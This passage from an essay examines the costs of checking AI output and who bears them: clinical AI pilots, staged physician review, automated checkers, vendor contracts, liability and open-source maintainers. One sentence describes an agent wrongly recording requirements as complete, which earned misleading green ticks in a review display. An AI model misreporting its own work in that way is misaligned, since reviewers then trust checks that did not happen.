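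Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 gave the right answer in 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. At 10,000 audits a year, the difference is 960 reviews, which a buyer would not have expected from the accuracy figures alone. A target of 76% still allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, so these results illustrate the method more than they describe an acceptable service. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that sells evaluation services.

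Confidence is only one way to choose what to review. In the example with 50 errors in 10,000 drafts, suppose half of the errors occur in 1,000 drafts about complicated cases. Reviewing one of those drafts is worth $8.75, compared with 97 cents for any other draft. The organisation should check all 1,000 complicated drafts, which would cost $3,000 and avoid $8,750 of harm, and only a random sample of the rest. It needs the random sample to find errors in drafts that nobody thought were risky.

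For agents that act on their own, the timing of a check matters as well. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests for approval lead people to consent out of habit. They recommend that people focus on actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or uncertain, or that affect someone other than the user. For example, an agent may need no approval to read a file, but it should get approval before making a payment or sending a message. By that reasoning, a check after the payment is less useful because the organisation can then avoid only the harm it can still undo.

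### Oversight that loosens in stages

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI writes patients' first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages.

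For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and approve it before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks. The next stage covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks. During it, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person. Before moving to a new stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

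Routine reviews per 1,000 prescriptions fall from 2,000 to 1,000 and then to 100. If a review takes three minutes and a physician's time is worth $150 an hour (both figures are invented), the review cost per prescription falls from $15, about three months' subscription, to 75 cents. Full review would be hard to sustain at Nolla's price, so the business probably depends on reaching the final stage.

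The early stages can detect common problems but not rare ones. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 170. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Those tests make it less likely that the AI makes frequent mistakes, but they can't show how patients react to treatment. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments, which limits the possible harm and makes acne a reasonable place to try this approach.

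Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. A physician who sees the AI's prescription first may go along with it, which would raise the agreement rate without making the AI safer. Nolla could test for this by asking physicians to write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's. It could also measure how often the two physicians agree with each other, because 95% agreement with the AI means something different if physicians agree only 93% of the time.

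Utah has stricter conditions for a pilot in which AI from another company, Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests in advance, and their rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%, and then check random samples each month. The stricter conditions are consistent with the rule, because a mistake with an antidepressant can do more harm than one with an acne cream.

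Savings can take a long time to arrive. A third company, Doctronic, uses an AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. After about three months, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to a status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Organisations budgeting for staged oversight should therefore allow for a long period of full review.

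The later stages also offer a different kind of protection, because Nolla's weekly and monthly reviews can stop a mistake from continuing or happening again, but the patient may already have used the wrong cream. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law that these reviews would not satisfy, since it counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the individual result before it reaches the patient. A hospital that copies Nolla's approach should also decide in advance what would send it back to full review. A major update to the model is an obvious trigger, because the earlier results come from the old version.

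### Better displays and automated checkers

A better display can reduce the time each review takes. With the new display in the Microsoft research, participants who recognised a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Across all answers, the time fell only from 233 seconds to 221, which saves about 20 cents per answer at $60 an hour. But participants who missed an error were more confident in their judgement with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks next to completed requirements may have contributed. The display followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as complete.

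An automated checker could save far more, because a second AI system can read every draft for very little money. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error and the checker catches 90% of errors in the company's tests. The organisation would expect errors to remain in only 0.2% of drafts. Each human review would then be worth 70 cents, so the organisation would stop reviewing. But suppose half of the errors come from a fault that both systems share, such as the same outdated drug guideline, and the checker misses all of those while catching 90% of the rest. Errors would then remain in 1.1% of drafts, and each cancelled review would have been worth $3.85, more than it cost.

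Economist Christian Catalini says in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that when two systems share assumptions, they can reinforce each other's errors and create false confidence. Using a different vendor's model as the checker may help, but models that learned from similar data can still share faults. Testing the checker on real errors made by the first system is more useful than testing it on randomly inserted errors, which may be much easier to catch.

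Buyers will often have to ask for this information. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, looking for evidence that something independent of the agent validated its work. They found clear evidence of this in only four, while 37 clearly described how the system records the agent's actions. Their sample was not representative, and companies may have independent checks that they don't publish.

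Even a checker that isn't independent can be useful if people use it in addition to other checks. UW Health's GPT-4o checker, for example, could help staff notice a sudden fall in accuracy across many notes.

### Shared monitoring

Hospitals that use the same AI products can also share the work of monitoring them. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust in England has piloted FAMOS, a service that monitors AI products from different vendors and lets hospitals compare results without moving patient data off site. The trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports that the service displays its measurements within 20 seconds of the AI producing a result. During the pilot, it revealed problems with image quality and showed that clinicians at one site accepted AI results with too little scrutiny. A hospital would find the second problem hard to recognise without another site for comparison.

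Haris Shuaib, who wrote the account, is chief executive of Newton's Tree, which supplies FAMOS. He gives no figures for costs or staff time, so the pilot doesn't show that sharing saves money. The pilot also still needed local work, with radiologists reviewing cases at regular intervals and comparing their own readings with the AI's.

How much time hospitals could save depends on which tasks they share. In the staffing estimate for 20 models, maintaining dashboards and checking weekly for failures took 468 of the 4,267 upkeep hours. Even if a shared service did all of that work, the hospital would save only 11% of those hours. Sharing the code for annual audits, which took 1,500 hours, could save more, though each hospital would still have to test the systems on its own patients.

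### When AI work costs less than checking it

These methods may become more important as AI gets cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of the move towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can work independently across many kinds of task. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long mistakes take to show. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

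Suppose a document costs $3 to generate and $3 to check. If the cost of generating it falls to three cents, checking makes up 99% of the total, and making generation free would save only another three cents. Staff time also limits how many documents can be checked. Staff with 1,000 hours a year for review can check 20,000 documents at three minutes each, whether the AI produces 20,000 or 200,000. Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones according to the cost of generating it and the cost of checking it.

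| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The main danger is in the runaway risk zone, where an organisation can profit from unchecked work while other people suffer some of the harm. If only $100 of the $500 harm in the example falls on the organisation, a $3 review is worth $1.40 to it and $7 to everyone together. The organisation will skip the review even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of skilled checkers, because junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

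The conclusion follows from the assumption that checking still takes human time. One reply is that more reliable systems need less checking. Suppose output grows from 20,000 documents to 200,000 while the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. There are still 400 errors, but a review is now worth only 70 cents, so the organisation stops doing full reviews. Only 0.2% of documents now reach their readers with an error, compared with 0.6% when staff reviewed everything and caught 70% of the errors. But the number of errors that get through rises from 120 to 400. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people gain from the extra documents.

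Checking can also take less labour. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products did jobs that people could check within seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. For some longer jobs, a computer can do the checking without relying on another AI's judgement. It can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, or confirm that a staff roster covers every shift and gives nobody two shifts at once. People then only have to check that the proof proves the right statement or that the roster rules are complete, which may take minutes even when the work itself is very long.

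This reply is strongest where people can write down in advance what a correct answer must satisfy. It is weaker for software, because a program can pass all its tests and still fail in a situation nobody tested. With a clinical note, a computer can confirm that a drug dose matches the prescription, but someone who was at the visit still has to judge whether the note reflects what the patient said.

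## Working out who pays

A doctor spends time checking an AI-drafted note, but someone else may end up bearing the cost. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence, a term they mostly use for taxes. For example, a shop pays sales tax to the government, but its customers may bear most of it through higher prices. The cost of oversight can similarly shift from the person who does the work to an employer, a patient or an insurer.

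### One hour of review under four arrangements

Suppose an AI system adds one hour of review a week for a clinic doctor whose time is worth $100 an hour. The clinic pays $150 for an hour of overtime. The doctor sees three patients an hour and 60 a week, and each visit brings in $90 after the cost of supplies. (All these figures are invented.)

| Arrangement | Weekly loss to the clinic | Who bears the cost |
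|---|---|---|
| The doctor reviews in the evening without pay | $0 | The doctor, who loses an hour of free time |
| The clinic pays overtime | $150 | The clinic |
| The doctor reviews during clinic hours and sees three fewer patients | $270 | The clinic, and the three patients, who wait longer or go elsewhere |
| The clinic pays overtime and charges $2.50 more per visit | $0 | Patients or their insurers |

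The work is the same in every row. If the doctor does it unpaid in the evening, the accounts don't record a cost for it, and a manager could easily conclude that review is free.

Whether oversight work is paid often depends on the employment contract. A salaried doctor whose contract sets no limit on hours will probably finish the reviews at home without extra pay, while a nurse on an hourly wage can claim overtime. Bargaining power also matters, because a specialist who is hard to replace can insist on protected time and a junior doctor usually can't.

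Whether patients lose appointments depends on spare capacity. If three slots a week usually stay empty, the doctor can use them for review and nobody waits. Who bears the loss also depends on how the clinic is funded. A clinic with a fixed annual budget loses no income when it sees three fewer patients, so the whole loss falls on those patients.

Competition limits what the clinic can charge. If rival clinics don't have to pay for the extra hour, patients may leave rather than pay $2.50 more. If every clinic in town uses a similar system, they can all raise their prices, unless the government sets them.

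Who bears the cost of review can change over time. A doctor who spends an hour a week on unpaid reviews may eventually resign, and the clinic then has to pay for recruitment. If the same software saves the doctor two hours of typing a week, the doctor still gains an hour overall, unless the clinic fills the saved time with more visits. Anyone tracing the cost of review should therefore trace the savings too, because the person who does the checking may also gain the most.

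### Frontline staff and middle managers

At a public hospital in Denmark, doctors dictate notes to speech-recognition software, then correct and label its mistakes. Medical secretaries check the labelled corrections and send them to the supplier, which uses them to update its language model. For *The Lack of Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vase (2025) shadowed three clinicians there during three months of fieldwork in 2022. The clinicians made 1,208 corrections in 20 shifts, or about 60 a shift and one for every 16 words.

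According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI was supposed to ease doctors’ workload* (2026), doctors spend hours correcting errors. That may be true, but Vase's paper doesn't measure how long corrections take. It gives an average of 602 corrections a month, based on ten shifts. If each took ten seconds, they would take an hour and 40 minutes a month, and if each took 30 seconds, about five hours. The ten and 30 seconds are invented for illustration.

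The software also moved work from one occupation to another. Secretaries used to schedule X-rays and other tests while they typed up a doctor's dictation. Now that doctors produce their own notes, they have to schedule the tests too. Some print out the record and mark it with a code so that a secretary can make the booking. The hospital gave doctors no extra time for this, so its staff absorbed the extra work at first, and patients were also affected if doctors had less time for them.

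The supplier gained free training data. Vase writes that time meant for patient care was "essentially repurposed by external suppliers". Doctors should get better recognition from the system in return, but a technical error stopped one department's corrections from reaching the supplier for a year without anyone noticing, so the extra labelling done that year helped no one.

Managers had little reason to see a problem. The software gave each user a recognition rate that started at 100% and fell with every correction, so it appeared perfect for anyone who corrected nothing. The supplier's figure for the department was above 95%, but only one of the three clinicians reached 95%, and only at the top of his range.

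In later work on speech recognition at a Danish hospital, Vase and colleagues call the effort of keeping this collaboration going across organisations "overhead work". Vase and Lipp argue in *Meantime Maintenance* that the promise of future repairs helps keep a faulty system in use while staff deal with its errors. Three clinicians at one hospital are too few to show how common this is, and current AI scribes probably make fewer mistakes. But the transfer of scheduling from secretaries to doctors could happen even with error-free software.

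Clinical staff can also do this work as a recognised part of their job. *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare* (2022) draws on three case studies, including one of a model that lists patients who may have advanced heart failure. A nurse reads the listed patients' charts and decides who needs a specialist. The nurse then finds each patient's current doctor, explains the risk, and books the appointment if the doctor agrees. Legal and compliance problems ruled out a more automated procedure. The nurse also records the correct stage of each patient's illness, and the team uses those records to measure the model's accuracy.

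A nurse coordinator ran this process and met the lead physicians every week, so the health system probably paid for most of the time through an ordinary salary. The paper doesn't report the hours. In another of its case studies, some family doctors did not know what to do after learning that a patient was likely to drop out of treatment. They had no nurse coordinator, and working out what to do next also takes time.

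In offices, the extra work often falls to middle managers. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit organisation, held two workshops in July 2026, one for mid-level professionals and one for executives. *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women* (Husler, 2026) reports that participants described reviewing AI output, training colleagues and coordinating between departments. Job descriptions and performance reviews often left these tasks out. Middle managers frequently said they had taken on these tasks, and some participants said more of the work fell to women.

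Meanwhile, the executives wondered whether they would still need middle managers. If a company removes them, someone else will have to review the output or nobody will. *Invisible work of AI adoption* (Neely, 2026) argues that the gain may be real for the person who generates the output but largely transferred from the person who has to check it. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure time, so the claim about women in particular needs better evidence. Some surveys do estimate hours. *Botsitting* (Crick, 2026) cites one from the software company Glean that estimates 6.4 hours a week. But these surveys rely on memory and usually don't show who bears the cost.

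### What the vendor's invoice leaves out

When a hospital does pay for oversight, the cost is spread over many budgets. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals should add up the costs of engineering, validation, monitoring and oversight instead of judging a system by the vendor's bill. Its example is Vanderbilt's launch of an ambient scribe, which ten people worked on even though each extra user apparently cost nothing.

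The vendor's fee can be a small fraction of the labour cost. Microsoft's scribe costs $0.25 a session under one of its pricing plans. If a doctor whose time is worth $150 an hour takes three minutes to check the draft (both figures are invented), the check costs $7.50, or 30 times the fee.

A hospital may also compensate the vendor with data. Some agreements let the vendor use clinical records commercially, for example to train new models, without sharing the profits. The hospital can then give up more than a low price suggests. Patients who would object to that use of their records also bear part of the burden.

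Even the fee is hard to predict when the vendor defines the unit. With Microsoft's scribe, an outpatient visit counts as one session, but a hospital stay may count as several. Other products charge by the token, a fragment of text the model processes. Natarajan and colleagues cite a comparison of two of OpenAI's methods for splitting text into tokens. The same text needed 1.57 times as many tokens in Spanish as in English with one method, and 1.33 times as many with the other. So a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients may pay more for the same work.

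Engineers can reduce these fees. In one study, sending 50 questions about a record in a single request cost up to 17 times less than sending them separately. But the hospital pays the engineers, and must pay them again when the vendor changes its prices or models. Natarajan and colleagues did not measure any hospital's total cost, so their short commentary is most useful as a list of expenses to look for.

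### Vendors that do the checking themselves

Some vendors employ people to check the output before customers see it. In the heart-monitor study, staff at Octagos Health dismissed needless alerts that a clinic would otherwise have had to review. One of the three products in *Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care* is a tablet-based scribe that includes help from a remote person. The clinic pays for this labour through the fee, but the vendor has to recruit the reviewers and cover for them when they are ill.

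If the fee is fixed, the vendor also bears the risk that checking takes longer than expected. That gives it a reason to make the software more accurate, a reason it lacks when customers do the checking for free. But it could also check less carefully, so the customer still needs a way to measure how many errors are missed. When the contract is renewed, the vendor can try to recover its costs by raising the price.

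Software engineers do some of this work after launch. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent inside an electronic health record (EHR) system and analyses 107 comments from its live use. The most common complaint, in 42 of them, was that the agent failed to turn its notes into structured actions in the patient's chart. One clinician reported an almost perfect note that listed a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. The engineers traced this to vague instructions on telling speakers apart, and also switched to a speech-to-text service better at recognising who was talking. Clinicians spent time finding and reporting the faults, but one repair could spare every other user the same correction.

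Vendors can run short of reviewers too. Anthropic had its Claude models search widely used open-source software for security flaws. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which Anthropic's staff had been able to review only about 6,000. If reviewing each of the remaining 23,000 took an hour (an invented figure), the backlog would occupy 13 people for a year. A vendor in this position can hire more reviewers, leave the findings unused, or let the recipients check them.

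### Open-source maintainers

Those recipients are the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use for free. Maintainers repair faults and decide which changes to accept, and many are volunteers. They have no contract with the company that sends them a report, and no customers they could pass the cost on to.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received, so only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix. If each of the others takes two hours to examine (an invented figure), maintainers would need close to 10,000 hours before writing any repairs.

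VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that Anthropic's new scanning service shifts the work of validation to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, so they examined a little over two reports for each real vulnerability. The sepsis alert at Michigan required almost eight reviews for each true case, but the nurses there did those reviews as part of a salaried job, whereas a maintainer may be working unpaid in their free time.

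Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and concluded that only part of it holds. Most of the ledger's 37,966 entries never reached a maintainer, and the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products with Anthropic's models and repair quietly. The low number of fixes therefore can't be used to judge the whole project, but it does support the narrower point that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them.

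Maintainers and the millions of people who use their software also benefit from these reports, since an attacker might otherwise find the flaws first. The scanning service is free, and projects have to opt in. Requiring consent is fairer than sending unrequested reports, but it doesn't reduce the maintainers' work. Anthropic would bear more of the cost if it also paid for their time or supplied tested fixes.

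Code contributions, like security reports, are part of the problem. The organisers of a workshop at CSCW, a research conference on computer-supported cooperative work, write that AI has made some contributors more productive while maintainers deal with an influx of AI-generated code. A contributor can generate a change in minutes without reading it, which leaves the reading to the maintainer. Asking contributors to show that they have tested their changes would shift some of the work back to the contributors.

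### Patients, insurers and taxpayers

When a false positive leads to an unnecessary test, the patient has to go through it and may have to pay part of the bill. In the Swedish mammography trial, however, AI saved radiologists time without a large increase in false alarms. Radiologists using AI called back 44 more women but also found 41 more cancers.

Missed cases are harder to trace. When the algorithm at Penn failed to prompt a conversation about end-of-life care, the patient and family lost the chance to plan, and that loss didn't appear on any invoice. A hospital that cuts its search for missed cases saves staff time immediately, but the patients who are harmed may never find out.

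A company can charge customers for checking through its price, but it may not charge them the full amount at first. At Nolla's acne service in Utah, double review of one prescription costs about as much as three months' subscription, by the earlier estimate. The company or its investors must cover the part that customers don't pay until the state allows it to check less. After that, if the price stays the same, the company keeps the saving and patients bear any added risk.

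Insurers usually pay for a service and not for the oversight behind it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays most hospitals a set amount for each admission, depending on the diagnosis. A hospital that spends 156 hours reviewing sepsis alerts gets no more for its patients than one that spends 42. Medicare's billing code for remotely checking an insertable heart monitor covers up to 30 days, however many alerts arrive. A clinic therefore bears the cost of reviewing excess alerts, and keeps the saving from a good filter until Medicare lowers the rate.

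Insurers do bear some other costs of AI. They pay for the extra appointments and more complex visits that physicians billed after starting to use the AI scribe Abridge, and they can recover the money through premiums. Natarajan and colleagues also expect insurers' coverage decisions to influence which AI products a hospital can afford.

In publicly funded systems, taxpayers pay the wages of the people who oversee the AI. The Danish doctors were on the public payroll while they labelled training data for a private supplier. A public hospital usually can't raise its prices or its budget during the year, so extra oversight work is likely to mean longer waits for patients, and the finance ministry would see no increase in spending.

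### How product design moves the work

A product's design can determine who does the checking before anyone negotiates a contract. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) studied a pilot in general practices and hospital clinics across two counties in the English Midlands. The researchers collected data from 45 people and watched consultations for 16 hours. Some clinicians used a scribe built into the electronic health record, others used a standalone product on a mobile phone, and some had tried both.

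The standalone scribe was easy to adopt, but each clinician had to check the draft and paste it into the record. One hospital clinician also copied the patient's history, medications and test results from the record into the scribe.

The integrated scribe required far more work before launch. The vendor, the health service and clinicians had to develop and test templates, then connect the software to systems for letters, discharge summaries and referrals. One manager expected this to take at least three months. Changing a template later required the vendor's approval and more testing, because the template had to work at several sites. This frustrated clinicians who wanted a small change to their own letters.

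Integration can still be worthwhile if enough people use the product. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours to set up and saves one minute of copying per consultation. It pays back the hours after 60,000 consultations, which 50 clinicians who each see 25 patients a day would reach in 48 working days. Five clinicians would need almost two years. (These figures are invented, and leave out upkeep.)

Even with the integrated product, many clinicians in the pilot spent substantial time between consultations removing needless detail, reorganising summaries and adding missing information such as drug doses. Secretaries did some of this editing too. Participants reported no material time savings overall, and none supported a full launch of the integrated product at that stage. The follow-up interviews took place only about a month after people started, so the study can't show whether the set-up work would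 have saved time later. Participants also found it hard to estimate their time, and the researchers dropped their plan to measure it.

Long AI-written notes shift some of the work to the next reader. One general practitioner said it took five minutes to read the AI's note on a patient's last consultation, compared with 20 seconds for the doctor's own brief notes. A study that measures only how long a note takes to write would count the AI scribe as a success even if every later reader lost several minutes.

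Vendors' sales methods can also determine who pays. Some vendors offered the software free to individual clinicians, hoping that the health service would buy it later. The clinician gets a useful tool at no charge, but the organisation has to deal with privacy, safety and incompatible products. Cresswell and colleagues recommend short contracts with a limited number of licences, which would at least limit the cost of a bad choice.

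### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between the vendor, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the vendor must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to tell the vendor about serious incidents. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data that deployers may supply.

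These duties have not started yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as education and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

A duty to oversee AI doesn't come with funding. Article 26 mentions support but sets no number of hours. A hospital could name a trained nurse as the overseer of five systems and leave that nurse's other duties unchanged. The nurse would then have to do the oversight in unpaid time or rush the reviews, which would leave patients worse off. Naming an overseer helps to fill the responsibility vacuum in hospitals only if that person has time for the work.

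The division of duties is also less clear for AI agents, because one company may supply the model, another may build the agent and a third may use it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what each company knows about the system. A deployer that can't see why an agent acted as it did may have to spend longer investigating, even if the cause lies in another company's model.

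In the United States, medical device manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale and report serious problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals must notify the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death, and the manufacturer when it may have caused a serious injury. Federal law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Vendors of exempt software avoid the cost of approval because the law relies on clinicians to check the recommendations.

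The FDA also lets a vendor seeking approval agree on a plan for future changes. The vendor can then update the AI within that plan without a new application, as *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* explains. This could save the vendor work, and patients may get improvements sooner. But each hospital still has to check how the new version performs locally, so more frequent updates could add to the hospital's work.

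Some state laws require a person to make the decision. Since January 2025, California has prohibited health insurers from letting AI alone deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, so a physician or another qualified health professional has to decide. The insurer pays for that person's time and may recover the money through premiums. To illustrate with an invented wage and invented times, a two-minute review at $150 an hour would cost $5, and a 20-minute review would cost $50. Insurers therefore have a strong financial reason to keep reviews short, and requiring a person to decide doesn't guarantee that they will review the case carefully.

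### Liability and the "moral crumple zone"

A reviewer who misses an error may also get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation and its maker. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which attention centred on the operators' mistakes.

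A doctor who signs AI-drafted notes could end up in the same position. If a hospital gives the doctor no time to read the drafts and a wrong dose gets through, the signature makes the doctor look responsible. *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which wrong recommendations about antidepressants significantly affected the accuracy of mental health professionals' decisions. Years of experience did not make such errors easy to recognise.

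If reviewers could never be liable, some would sign without reading, and patients would lose a safeguard. It seems fair to hold a doctor responsible for missing an obvious error in a draft the doctor had time to read. It is much less fair when the hospital set a pace that made careful reading impossible, or when the error could not be seen in the draft.

Liability affects how much checking an organisation is willing to pay for. In the earlier example, an organisation that bore only $100 of the $500 harm from an error would skip a $3 review. If the law made it bear $300, the review would be worth $4.20 to the organisation, which would then pay for it. The review becomes worth its price when the organisation bears about $214 of the harm. A rule that moved the liability to the individual doctor would instead give the doctor a reason to check in the evening without pay.

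European law is moving some of this risk to vendors. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, but they will still have to show that the defect caused the harm. A vendor may respond with better testing, a higher price or longer instructions on what users must check, and longer instructions would shift part of the cost back to the reviewers.

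### Whether vendors should pay for hospitals' monitoring

Hospitals that monitor an AI product create information that its vendor can use. Radiologists in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* described saving incorrect results for the vendor, comparing AI findings with their own reports, and reviewing cases that colleagues had flagged. Some had time for this in their job plans, but one said, "I had to do it voluntarily without getting paid for this work".

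Two of the 16 radiologists thought vendors should compensate hospitals with money, a discount, paid research time or help writing up the results. Vendors have a legal duty to monitor their products, so without the hospitals' help they would have to pay someone else to do some of this work. They also decide when to update the software, and they can use what one hospital finds to improve the product for all their customers. Some vendors gave hospitals more support than others, and one radiologist's vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback.

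Several others thought most of the responsibility belonged with hospitals, because clinicians have a duty of care. One did not want vendors to "mark their own homework". Payment could worsen that problem if a hospital came to depend on the money and became reluctant to report bad results. Hospitals also need to monitor things that a vendor can't control, such as whether staff follow the alerts or accept them too readily.

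Sixteen interviews are too few to show how widely radiologists hold either view. The interviewer also worked for a radiology AI company at the time and knew nine of the participants professionally, which may have made some of them less willing to criticise vendors.

Compensation might not reduce the average hospital's costs. At $100,000 for a full-time post of 1,800 hours, the Stanford team's 75-hour repeat audit costs about $4,200 in labour. If a vendor paid every customer that amount and raised its yearly fee to match, nobody would be better off. But if it paid only the hospitals that did the audit, the others would help cover the cost through their fees. At present, a hospital that monitors carefully bears the whole cost, while others benefit from the faults it finds. Compensation is therefore most useful for getting more hospitals to monitor, provided that payment doesn't depend on the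 results.

Vendors could reasonably pay for work that their changes cause or that serves all their customers, and hospitals could pay for checking local data and practice. The contract can set out this division.

| Contract term | Cost it would move to the vendor |
|---|---|
| Advance notice of updates, and payment for retesting | Hours the hospital spends on checking a new version |
| Fee reduction if needless alerts exceed an agreed number | Part of the extra review time |
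| Payment or a discount for monitoring data | Time spent collecting data that the vendor uses |
| Compensation for harm caused by software faults | Claims that the hospital or its staff would otherwise pay |
| Help with moving to another product | Part of the work of retiring the system |

For products with usage fees, Natarajan and colleagues also recommend that the contract show how the vendor's billing units relate to something the hospital can budget for, such as visits, and require the vendor to disclose any change in prices or units. They advise hospitals to design their work so that they can replace one product with another. A hospital that can credibly leave has more bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

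The alert term needs a number that both sides accept, and a silent trial can supply one. If the trial produces 500 false alerts a month and the hospital later gets 1,500, reviewing the extra 1,000 takes about 83 hours a month at five minutes each. The vendor may fairly object that a new scanner or a change in the hospital's patients caused the increase, so the contract also has to specify who investigates the cause and who pays for the investigation.

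Large hospital groups are more likely to get such terms than a small hospital buying alone, though small hospitals can negotiate together. Vendors will probably ask for a higher fee in return. In the staffing estimate for 20 models, each model needed two 20-hour retests a year, which together took about $2,200 worth of labour. If the vendor does all of that retesting for an extra $1,500 a year, the hospital gains about $700 in the value of staff time, though not necessarily in cash.
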